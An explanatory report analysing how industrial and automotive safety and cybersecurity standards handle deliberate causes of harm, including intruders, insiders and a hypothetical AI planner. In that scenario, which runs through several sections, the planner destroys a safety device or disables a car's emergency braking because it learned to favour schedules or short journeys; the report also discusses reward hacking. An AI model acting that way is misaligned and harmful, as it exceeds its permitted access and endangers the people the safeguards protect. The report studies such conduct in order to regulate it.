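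Systematic failures are hard to reconcile with the numerical targets because, as IEC concedes in the 2025 draft, their probability "cannot in general be quantified". IEC still lets a company claim that a safety function meets its target if the company has satisfied all the standard's requirements, which become stricter as the SIL rises. For the software in a SIL 2 device, the figure of one failure in more than a century is therefore based on evidence about how people wrote and checked the program, rather than on a count of failures over that time.

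### A deliberate cause in the 2010 edition

In the first edition, clause 7.4.2.3 required a team to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use that the operator did not intend but that common human behaviour can bring about. Ladkin points out that the phrase suits cyberattacks badly, because finding an exploitable flaw in digital equipment can take a skilled person months or years, and few people could do it at all.

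The 2010 edition added "malevolent or unauthorised action" to the list. Because of the "or", the phrase also covers the technician who bypasses the protective device to meet a production target. A deliberate cause now passes through the standard as follows:

1. Under clause 7.4.2.3, the team must determine the hazards of the equipment and its control system under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, malevolent or unauthorised action included.
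2. If the team finds that such an action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, it *should* carry out a security threats analysis.
3. Under clause 7.5.2.2, a team that has identified security threats *should* undertake a vulnerability analysis in order to specify security requirements.
4. Under an annex to Part 3, the safety manual for a software component must give details of any security measures that its makers may have taken. Part 2, on hardware, does not mention security.

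In IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the two security analyses are optional. The standard also does not specify requirements for security policies or for the services needed to carry them out (scope clause 1.2 m)). The notes refer readers to IEC 62443, a separate series on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance.

Ladkin's main criticism is that a company can follow all of these steps without protecting anything. The security requirements in the third step need not address the threats the team found, and nobody has to fulfil them before the system goes into service. Ladkin adds that engineers have not agreed on what a "security threats analysis" or a "vulnerability analysis" is.

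The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is also hard to apply. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, got into a guarded Iranian facility and attacked its centrifuges. Many people would have called such an attack unforeseeable in 2009. Ladkin asks whether an ordinary company with a few centrifuges should now foresee one too. The software exists and others may have copied it, but the state that probably built it has no interest in that company. The 2017 attack on a plant's safety controller raises the same difficulty.

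A defender of the standard could reply that it already requires companies to reduce the risk from every hazard they identify, whatever the cause. The strength of this reply depends on what the attacker does. According to the chapter on the two standards, an attacker can create a hazard, make a known hazard more frequent, or stop a safety function from working.

If an intruder overheats the reactor, the shut-off works as it would after any other overheating, and the reply holds. The reply is weaker if the intruder overheats the reactor every day, because a shut-off that fails once in 500 demands would then fail after about 500 days on average, when its designers had planned for 5,000 years. If the intruder disables the shut-off, the reply fails altogether, because the measure meant to reduce the risk no longer works.

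The lost device on the press is a case of this last kind. Clause 7.4.2.3 also fits this case poorly, because the clause concerns hazards of the equipment and its control system, and the protective device is part of neither. A careful team would still consider an attack on the device, but the wording does not clearly require this. Ladkin's criticism therefore seems right for the cases that matter most.

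Ladkin argues that English law already requires more, since a company's duty of care obliges it to identify such hazards and address them. When the duty of care came up in a meeting, the chair answered that "we are not concerned with the law here". Ladkin proposed replacing each "should" with "shall" and requiring companies to fulfil their security requirements. A rival proposal would have removed malevolent action from the hazard analysis. Its supporters argued that safety and security are different qualities and need different documents. Ladkin suspects that the way companies organise the two also played a part, because safety departments employ specialist engineers, while security departments have traditionally looked after fences, locks and guard dogs.

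### The mandatory assessment in IEC 61511

IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries, goes further by making protection against security risks compulsory, at least in general terms. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition states that a security risk assessment "shall be carried out" for the plant's protective systems. The assessment must describe the devices, the threats to them, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures taken. Clause 11.2.12 then requires the design to have the necessary resilience against the risks identified. IEC (2026) still sells this edition, with a 2017 amendment.

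Clause 8.2.4 also departs from the usual division by intent. It lists "unintended events resulting from human error" as threats alongside intentional attacks, so the security analysis covers accidents. IEC 61508 does the reverse by including deliberate acts in a safety analysis.

The chapter on the two standards recounts a 1992 case, recorded by the British institute Chatham House, in which a contractor was maintaining a nuclear plant's software remotely. Malicious software on the contractor's computer got into the control system during the work. Whoever wrote it presumably meant harm, but the contractor was only doing maintenance. An assessment limited to deliberate intruders could easily miss that route.

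Other clauses of IEC 61511 require access protection for bypasses, program changes and similar functions. The chapter criticizes them for giving no guidance on who should have access. A plant can make its security guards patrol in pairs, but if one guard uses a keyboard, the other may not be able to see what they are doing. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter on this point.

The press is not a process plant, so IEC 61511 would not apply to it. The owners of the reactor would have to carry out the assessment.

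### Security levels that start with accidents

IEC 62443, the series to which the safety standards refer, also covers more than deliberate attacks. It grades protection by security level (SL), and in an overview of the series IEC ties the levels to the strength of a potential adversary. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* gives the wording:

| Level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental violation |
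| SL 2 | Intentional violation with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Intentional violation with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | As SL 3, but with extended resources and high motivation |

SL 0 has no requirements. SL 1, the first level with any, covers carelessness and chance. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* lists its cause as "mistakes" and its means as "non-intentional". *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), from ISCI, which runs a certification scheme for control products, states that SL 1 capabilities do not address intentional attacks and recommends SL 2 as the minimum for that reason. In IEC 62443, intent therefore separates two levels of security rather than safety from security.

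The AI planner is hard to place on this scale. Destroying a safety device is neither casual nor coincidental, so the lowest level doesn't fit. The higher levels describe a violator's means, resources, skills and motivation. A program could in principle have all of these, though the drafters probably had people in mind.

The controls apply to programs as well as people. SEW-Eurodrive's *Meaning of the security level* reports that SL 1 already requires a component to identify and authenticate all its users, including software processes. This requirement would not stop the planner, which has valid access and would log in correctly. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the series on system requirements, also has sections on enforcing authorisation and on *least privilege*, the principle that each user gets only the access it needs. A scheduling program does not need to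 be able to destroy a protective device, so a plant that applied the principle strictly would have denied the planner access to the device, whatever objective the planner had learned.

### The third edition

National committees finished voting on the final draft of IEC 61508's third edition on 13 November 2026, but IEC has not yet published the edition. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

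The 2025 draft and the final text differ on Ladkin's point. The draft's scope clause said that the standard contains no binding requirements on malevolent action from a cybersecurity risk, apart from those in the hazard and risk analysis. However, the next sentence called it "essential that measures be taken" throughout all relevant phases of a system's life if an assessment had found a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk. "Essential" is neither "shall" nor "should", so an assessor might have struggled to enforce that sentence, but it would at least have directed companies to act on the risks they found.

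The scope summary for the final draft, which IEC (2026) issued under the same title, keeps the first sentence, with "security risk" in place of "cybersecurity risk", but omits the second. The second sentence could still appear elsewhere in the text, but this is unlikely because the accompanying list of changes limits the security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. The draft adopts neither of the proposals that Ladkin describes. Malevolent action stays in the hazard analysis, and companies still have to look elsewhere for a duty to protect against it.

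### Three classes of AI technology

The third edition also covers artificial intelligence, which it calls a matter of "software technology class". The classes come from TR 5469, whose drafters noted in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some prohibited it. TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how well existing methods can show that it has the properties safety requires:

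- *Class I*: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function with parameters that an engineer chose by hand could qualify.
- *Class II*: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- *Class III*: existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods close the gap.

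One product can contain parts from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. Engineers often cannot understand or verify the parameters a network learns in training.

A separate scale describes what the AI is used for. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a safety-related system, and B1 and B2 are for AI used only to help develop one. In each pair, 1 means the AI can make automated decisions and 2 means it cannot. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the protective system has to act. Level D is for AI that cannot affect the safety function because engineers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour.

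TR 5469 calls for an appropriate set of extra requirements for Class II at levels A1 to C. For Class III at those levels, it says that no suitable set was known when it was written. At level D, existing risk reduction concepts suffice for all three classes.

In the 2025 draft of Part 1, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it offers only SILs for the hardware that runs the software. BSI, the British standards body, put out a draft scope of Part 3 for comment. This scope is less clear, since it names all three classes in one sentence without explaining how Class III software could comply. The summary of the final text confirms that the classes remain but does not give the conditions for each.

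TS 22440 turns the advice of TR 5469 into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as a document for use with functional safety standards, and a BSI summary mentions general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when a round of voting and comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A company that wants to use Class II software under the new edition may therefore have to wait for the rules that allow it.

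### The five causes under IEC 61508

The table applies the 2010 edition to the lost device on the press.

| Cause | Type of failure | Malevolent or unauthorised action? | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | Random hardware | No | A failure rate within the SIL target |
| Coding error | Systematic | No | Development and checking methods suited to the SIL |
| Intruder | Systematic, if read literally | Both | Hazard analysis, if reasonably foreseeable |
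| Insider | Systematic, if read literally | Unauthorised, and malevolent if the technician meant harm | Hazard analysis, if reasonably foreseeable |
| AI planner | Systematic | Unauthorised | Hazard analysis, if reasonably foreseeable |

An intruder's attack can count as a systematic failure because the definition does not mention intent. If the intruder got in with a factory password, the loss has a definite cause, and only a change in procedure will prevent another. Engineers do not normally use the term this way, and the methods they use against systematic failure, such as design reviews and testing, are meant to catch mistakes.

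The term fits the planner more naturally. If the plant installs an identical new device, the planner will destroy that one too, just as a new device with the old program will again stay inactive after a restart. The remedy is to change the design, by retraining the planner or restricting its access.

The planner's act is also an unauthorised action, because nobody approved it. Clause 7.4.2.3 refers only to an action, not to who performs it. One could still object that only people can act without authorisation, and the 2025 draft gives this some support, since one item in its scope clause excludes precautions against "unauthorized persons" who damage a safety-related system. If that exclusion is limited to persons, however, it applies to the intruder, and the planner remains within the standard's scope.

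The planner's act is therefore both a systematic failure and an unauthorised action, and IEC 61508 requires the hazard analysis to include it on either ground if it is reasonably foreseeable. TR 5469 describes *reward hacking*, in which an AI system finds a way to score well that violates its designers' assumptions. Its example is a camera system, rewarded for detecting people, that follows them with its sensors and may miss critical events elsewhere. This description makes it harder for a plant owner to argue that nobody could have expected a scheduling program to attack a safety device. TR 5469 treats reward hacking as a safety risk and covers malicious inputs under a separate heading, so it places the behaviour most similar to the planner's on the safety side.

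Calling the act a systematic failure adds only limited protection. In the draft that BSI published, Part 3 applies to software that forms part of a safety-related system or helps to develop one. The planner does neither, so the strict software rules would apply to the makers of the protective device but would not restrict how the planner's developers train it.

The technology classes also cover AI outside the safety function. The planner would be Class II if engineers could show that training had not given it a dangerous goal. There is no dependable way to show this for a large trained model, so Class III fits better. Its usage level is at least C because it can affect the safety function, and TR 5469 contains no requirements for Class III AI at that level. The plant could still use the planner at level D if it first separated the planner from the protective device so thoroughly that the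 planner could no longer disable the device.

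## ISO 26262 and ISO 21448: behaviour measured against design intent

IEC 61508 separates a dangerous machine from the device that protects people from it. In a car the two are often the same, because people's safety depends on how the brakes and steering behave. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) gives this as one reason the car industry needed its own version of IEC 61508. That version, ISO 26262, first appeared in 2011 and covered passenger cars up to 3,500 kg. The 2018 edition covers all mass-produced road vehicles except mopeds.

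Automatic emergency braking is the closest thing in a car to the press's protective device. It stops the car if an obstacle is ahead and the driver does not react. The car can lose this function through the same five causes. In this case, the insider is a garage technician, and the car's AI planner has learned to prioritise short journeys and disables the braking because it causes delays.

### Whose intent the definitions use

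ISO 26262 builds its idea of safety from a chain of definitions, which Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out from the 2018 edition:

- *Malfunctioning behaviour* is a failure, or unintended behaviour, of an item "with respect to its design intent". An *item* is the system or group of systems under analysis.
- A *hazard* is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour.
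- *Harm* is physical injury or damage to people's health.
- A risk is *unreasonable* if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable.

ISO 26262 defines *functional safety* as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that damage to property does not count, so a damaged brake controller matters only if somebody could get hurt. The phrase about design intent is older than the current edition, since *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) quotes it with the clause numbers of the 2011 text.

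MIL-STD-882E does not specify whose intent makes harm "unintentional". In ISO 26262, the relevant intent is the designer's, and it applies to the system's behaviour rather than the harm. If an intruder disables the emergency braking, the car behaves in a way its designers did not intend, so on a literal reading this is malfunctioning behaviour, whatever the intruder wanted. Likewise, if the planner disables the braking on purpose, this is still "unintended behaviour" because the designers did not intend it.

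Under the ISO 26262 definition, dangerous behaviour that the designers intended is not a malfunction. Koopman and Widen describe a US recall of a driving system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, in breach of traffic law. In another case, drivers using a driving automation system repeatedly collided with stopped or crossing vehicles, and the manufacturer replied that its design intent was for the driver to avoid such situations. Koopman and Widen conclude that ISO 26262 rests on an implicit assumption that a system is safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly.

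An edit in 2018 may have strengthened that assumption. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that the 2011 definition of "failure" included a note naming incorrect specification as a source of failure. The 2018 edition dropped the note and defined a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. Part 10 still traces systematic faults to "design or specification issues", though, so the standard has not dropped specification mistakes entirely.

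### Rating the loss of emergency braking

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, measures how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent the harm, with C3 the hardest.

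Together the ratings give an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. If none of them is zero, a sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum means "QM", for quality management, which requires only the company's ordinary quality controls.

Sini and Violante (2020), in *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, rated the loss of emergency braking in 12 simulated tests, which they took from European and American test procedures. The simulated driver never braked. They based severity on the difference in speed at impact, with S3 starting at 36 km/h, and controllability on the time to collision, with C3 for less than 3 seconds and C1 for 4 seconds or more. Exposure was E4 throughout, since all the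 situations are common. Four of the tests show the range of results:

| Situation | Speed difference at impact | Time to collision | Ratings | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, approach at 50 km/h | 42 km/h | 8.9 s | S3, C1, E4 | 8 | B |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes hard | 41 km/h | 1.0 s | S3, C3, E4 | 10 | D |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes gently | 22 km/h | 3.8 s | S1, C2, E4 | 7 | A |
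| Slower car ahead | 21 km/h | 28 s | S1, C1, E4 | 6 | QM |

Seven of the 12 tests came out at B.

To simulate the malfunction, Sini and Violante disabled the braking function without warning the driver. They did not need to specify a cause, and at this early stage of a project engineers don't yet know how the system might fail. The simulated car would hit a stationary car ahead at 42 km/h, and the rating would be B, whether the cause was a worn relay, an intruder or the planner.

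None of the three scales measures how likely the function is to fail. MIL-STD-882E requires an estimate of how likely the mishap is, which is hard to give when the mishap depends on an intruder's decision. The ISO 26262 rating avoids that problem by leaving the likelihood of the cause until later. The resulting ASIL determines how rigorously the company must develop the system. According to Part 10, an ASIL mainly sets requirements against systematic failures, with numerical targets only for random hardware failures. Neither kind of requirement is designed to stop someone from deliberately making the brakes fail.

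The driver's intent did affect the rating at one point. A safety goal normally takes the highest level among the hazardous events it covers, which here would be D, but Sini and Violante chose B. They argued that the D case was a foreseeable misuse, because the driver was deliberately keeping too close to the car ahead and emergency braking would not override the accelerator. This is debatable, because in their own simulations the working system avoided the crash in every test, including this one, so losing it did make a difference. They also cite research in which groups of engineers rated the same safety goal differently and sometimes changed their minds.

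According to *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), engineers must also simplify the analysis by presuming that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly. This is reasonable for a worn relay, because the wear has no effect on the steering. But an intruder or a planner with access to both systems could disable them together.

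### Dangerous cars without faults

A robotaxi ran into the back half of an articulated bus. According to Koopman and Widen, it had detected both halves but was tracking the front one and ignored the back one. Carmakers wrote ISO 21448 to address hazards like this, which can arise without any fault in systems that depend on sensors and complex algorithms.

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it, whereas ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), examines the intended function itself (ISO, 2022). ISO 21448 adapts the definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 by replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a team can identify a hazard without showing that the behaviour departed from the design intent. Rolling through a stop sign can therefore be a hazard under ISO 21448 even if the vehicle was designed to do so.

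The causes it covers are *functional insufficiencies*, of which there are two kinds:

- An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A cruise control might follow too closely because nobody specified the right distance, or a car might not handle an uncommon road sign because the sign was missing from the specification.
- A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor with too short a range or a processor that is too slow.

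Either kind may also leave the system unable to detect or counter certain driver mistakes. The definition says "possibly incomplete", so it also covers a complete specification that contributes to danger. It can therefore cover a bad decision that the designers made on purpose, which matters for the stop signs.

An insufficiency causes a dangerous reaction only when a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a driving scenario, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a car and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the error.

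Engineers therefore try to find dangerous scenarios that nobody yet knows about, make them safe, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating that risk. Koopman and Widen doubt that the search can be complete enough before a car goes on sale. If the danger comes from a very large number of situations, each extremely rare, many will remain undiscovered however long the testing lasts. ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release, but they read it as presuming that the car is already acceptably safe at release.

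Koopman and Widen also argue that low risk is not enough. If a study showed that rolling through stop signs prevented rear-end collisions and reduced injuries overall, many people would still object to a machine that routinely broke the law. They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, including legal and ethical ones, with a limit on risk as just one of them. A defender of the existing definition could answer that "unreasonable" already refers to society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen reply that companies have an incentive to read definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest.

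### Misuse and feature abuse

ISO 21448 covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, where misuse means using the system in a way the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. *Direct* misuse can help cause the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver activates a highway function in a city, where the car does not react to a stop sign. *Indirect* misuse makes the behaviour harder to control or the accident worse, as when a driver falls asleep while supposed to be supervising the car.

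ISO 21448 excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, hazards of the technology itself (such as eye damage from a laser sensor), and electric shock and fire unless the function directly causes them. Two other exclusions concern intent. They are "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls *feature abuse*.

Misuse and feature abuse can be hard to tell apart. A driver who turns on a highway function in a city also acts deliberately, and the manual may forbid it, yet ISO lists this as misuse, so the distinction has to depend on the word "clearly". Hanging a water bottle on the steering wheel to imitate the pull of a hand and then climbing into the back seat is probably feature abuse. In cases between these two, a manufacturer has some room to classify a predictable habit as abuse and leave it out of the analysis.

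The definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use intended to cause harm. A driver who deliberately runs somebody over in an unmodified car therefore commits no misuse in ISO's sense. Nor is this a cybersecurity threat, because the driver did not need to break into anything. Engineers leave such a case to the criminal law.

### Causes inside and outside the system

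The introduction to ISO 21448 contains a table that assigns each cause of a hazardous event to one or more standards. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

| Source of the hazard | Cause | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| System | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| System | Functional insufficiencies | ISO 21448 |
| System | Displays and controls that confuse, overload or fail to engage the user | ISO 21448, a European guideline |
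| System | Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| System | The technology itself, such as a laser beam | Specific standards |
| External factor | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| External factor | Attack that exploits security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| External factor | Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448, ISO 20077, ISO 26262, IEC 61508 |
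| External factor | Surroundings, such as weather and other road users | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |

The table mainly divides causes of harm by whether they lie inside or outside the system, not by whom the harm reaches. The external half includes attackers, rain and sleepy drivers, while the internal half includes AI algorithms and broken circuits. Intent matters only in the external half, where it helps separate attacks from misuse. The table has no row for feature abuse and so assigns it no standard.

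Under this arrangement, nobody has to decide whether an AI system "meant" to do something before assigning the problem to a team. If the algorithm is part of the vehicle, ISO 21448 covers its insufficiencies. ISO also lists unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm among the causes the standard was written to address.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the pending revisions

In December 2024, ISO published a separate document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full standard. It covers the risk of "undesired safety-related behaviour at the vehicle level" that arises from AI elements within the vehicle. The document concentrates on machine learning and includes chapters on training data, on deriving safety requirements for AI and on building an argument that the risk is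 acceptable.

The scope lists three causes: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. None of them depends on whether the AI acted on purpose. A deliberate act by the planner would have to count as an output insufficiency or a systematic error, unless someone could trace it to a hardware error. "Undesired" is broader than "unintended", since designers may not want behaviour even if it follows from what they specified. ISO does not say in the scope who must find the behaviour undesired.

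The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 depends on where the AI is located. The document covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety, but not how companies develop that AI. Its developers may use the document as a reference if their own field has no guidance.

ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. A full standard in several parts is meant to follow, and the project for the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, had a planned registration date in October 2026. Its draft scope replaces the three causes with a single phrase, "AI errors". Whether that phrase covers deliberate acts would depend on how the new vocabulary defines "error".

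ISO 26262 is also due for a new edition. In July 2024, ISO marked Part 1, the vocabulary, for revision. It has also marked *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis. The 2018 edition, including its phrase about design intent, is still current.

### The five causes in a car

All five causes make the car behave in a way its designers did not intend, so the wording of ISO 26262 covers them all. The table in ISO 21448 divides them more narrowly. The planner has two rows here because it might run in the car or in a fleet operator's office.

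| Cause | Inside or outside the system? | Standard that ISO 21448 points to |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure | Inside | ISO 26262 |
| Coding error | Inside | ISO 26262 |
| Intruder | Outside | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Insider | Outside | None clearly; ISO/SAE 21434 is closest |
| AI planner in the car | Inside | ISO 21448 |
| AI planner in the fleet office | Outside | ISO 21448, with others for external systems |

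The insider fits the table poorly because the table describes an attack as exploiting a vulnerability, which a technician with valid access may not need to do. The technician's deliberate alteration is also not misuse, because ISO excludes such alterations from that term.

### Could an AI commit feature abuse?

The text of ISO 21448 gives some support for treating the planner's act as feature abuse, which the standard excludes. The exclusion refers to "deliberate actions" without saying that a person must perform them. ISO defines an action as something that any actor in a scene does, and a note adds that an actor can be a person, an object or "another system". If the emergency braking is the function under analysis, the planner could be the other system that acts on it.

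Other parts of the text count against this reading. Feature abuse violates a system's intended *use*, which suggests a user, and a planner inside the car is part of the product that people use. The table also lists insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under "system", with no exception for purposeful ones. The exclusion probably exists because a manufacturer can reasonably refuse to answer for customers who knowingly defeat its product, and that reason does not apply to a planner the manufacturer built and installed itself.

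ISO 21448 is better read as covering the planner whether it is in the car or in the fleet office. A planner in the office is more like a user, since it sends commands to the car from outside, but the standard's scope expressly includes communication with a back office that can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a safety hazard.

The kind of insufficiency the act reveals depends on what the developers specified. If they asked for short journeys and never specified that the planner must leave the emergency braking alone, this is an insufficiency of specification. But if they did specify it and training still produced a planner that disabled the braking, the specification was sufficient. Nor does the act fit the definition of a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on technical capability, because the planner was capable of leaving the braking alone. One could call the training method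 the limited capability, though ISO's examples are of slow processors and sensors with limited range.

The team could instead treat the act as a departure from the intended function, which would make it a systematic fault under ISO 26262. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults anyway. The planner therefore falls under one standard or the other, but the choice affects what the team does next. It would apply development and checking methods suited to the ASIL under ISO 26262, or look for the triggering condition under ISO 21448.

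That would be an unusual triggering condition. Teams tend to look for conditions that make it harder for a car to perceive the road, such as fog, glare and strange road signs. The planner's condition could be ordinary heavy traffic, in which frequent braking makes journeys longer. The planner could perceive everything correctly and still disable the brakes, so the team would have to look for situations in which a safeguard interferes with the planner's goal.

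## ISO/SAE 21434: deliberate attacks by people

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it on a highway. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and cut the transmission. In another test at low speed, they disabled the brakes. The manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

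In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) trace the rise of automotive cybersecurity as an engineering discipline to remote takeovers and experiments on production cars. ISO and SAE International jointly published the ISO/SAE 21434 standard in August 2021. It replaced a 2016 SAE document and covers the electronics of mass-produced vehicles from concept to decommissioning.

### A condition of approval

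The standard is voluntary, but carmakers have a strong reason to follow it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers vehicle rules that many countries apply. One of them, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new types of vehicle. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its *cyber security management system*, the processes by which it finds, assesses and treats cyber risks. The system must cover development, production and the years until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years, and a manufacturer that loses it can also lose its approvals.

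The manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type that considers every threat listed in Annex 5. The authority checks the documents, has a vehicle tested, and must refuse approval if the assessment is missing.

The UNECE regulation does not require manufacturers to use ISO/SAE 21434. A footnote lists the standard, along with ISO 26262 and the forerunner of ISO 21448, as an example of what an approval authority's assessors should know. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes the requirements of the regulation and the standard as closely matched.

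### Where intent and people enter the definitions

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) builds its idea of risk from a chain of terms:

- An *asset* is an object that has value or contributes to value. It has properties worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability.
- A *damage scenario* is an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user.
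- A *threat scenario* is a "potential cause of compromise" of an asset's properties "in order to realize a damage scenario".
- An *attack path*, or *attack*, is a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario".
- An *attacker* is a "person, group, or organization that carries out an attack path".
- *Attack feasibility* is the ease of carrying out those actions, and *risk* combines it with the impact of the damage.

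ISO/SAE 21434 defines a threat scenario without mentioning a person or a deliberate act. The words "in order to" in the definition suggest a purpose, but they are awkward there because a cause such as a corrupted message has no purpose. Intent first appears in the definition of an attack path, and people in the definition of an attacker. The standard defines cybersecurity as sufficient protection against threat scenarios, so that definition requires neither intent nor people. But risk depends on attack feasibility, which only an attack path can have, so an analyst must identify deliberate actions to determine a risk value.

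These definitions don't require a wish to hurt people. An owner who defeats their car's speed limiter may only want to drive faster, but is still an attacker because they set out to compromise the limiter. Breier and Hou include owners among their five types of attacker because the damage can reach other road users. Clause 4 of the standard is narrower and describes the analysis as exploring what "abstract adversarial actors with malicious intent" might do. However, ISO/SAE labels that clause informational, so the wider definitions should prevail.

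The definition of an attack does not refer to permission either. The garage technician who deliberately disables the emergency braking is therefore an attacker, even if there is no vulnerability to exploit. ISO 21448 left this case unclear.

### Assessing an attack on the brakes

The central method of ISO/SAE 21434 is the *threat analysis and risk assessment*, or TARA. The standard illustrates it with an attack that makes a car brake when it should not. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, use a version of the same example. The analysis goes as follows:

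1. *Asset.* The team picks out the messages that control the braking. The property at stake is their integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or forged them.
2. *Damage scenario.* The car brakes fully at high speed for no reason, and the vehicle behind runs into it.
3. *Threat scenario.* Somebody forges messages to the brake controller on the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units.
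4. *Attack path.* The attacker breaks into the unit that handles the mobile connection, uses it to take over the gateway between the car's networks, and has the gateway send false braking requests.
5. *Impact.* The team rates the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.
6. *Attack feasibility.* The team rates the path as high, medium, low or very low. A high rating means that the attack takes little effort.
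7. *Risk value.* Impact and feasibility together give a number from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest risk.
8. *Treatment.* The company avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. It can avoid the risk by dropping the feature, reduce it with a message authentication code, or share it by buying insurance. If it shares or retains the risk, it must record its reasons and keep monitoring.

In the third step, ISO/SAE 21434 requires the team to state the asset, the compromised property and the cause of the compromise, but naming an attacker is optional.

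The same method works for the loss of emergency braking, where the property is availability and the damage scenario is a collision with whatever is ahead.

### Scoring the effort of an attack

ISO/SAE offers three ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed gives points for five kinds of effort, and a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou list the standard's example values:

| Factor | Points |
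|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 1 month: 4; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several bespoke items: 9 |

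A total of 0 to 13 points makes the feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose three people could disable a car's emergency braking. One is a remote intruder who has to find the way in. Another is an intruder who copies the method after somebody publishes it. The last is the garage technician. An analyst might score them like this:

| Factor | Original intruder | Copying intruder | Garage technician |
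|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 4 | 10 |
| Feasibility | Low | High | High |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | 3 | 5 | 5 |

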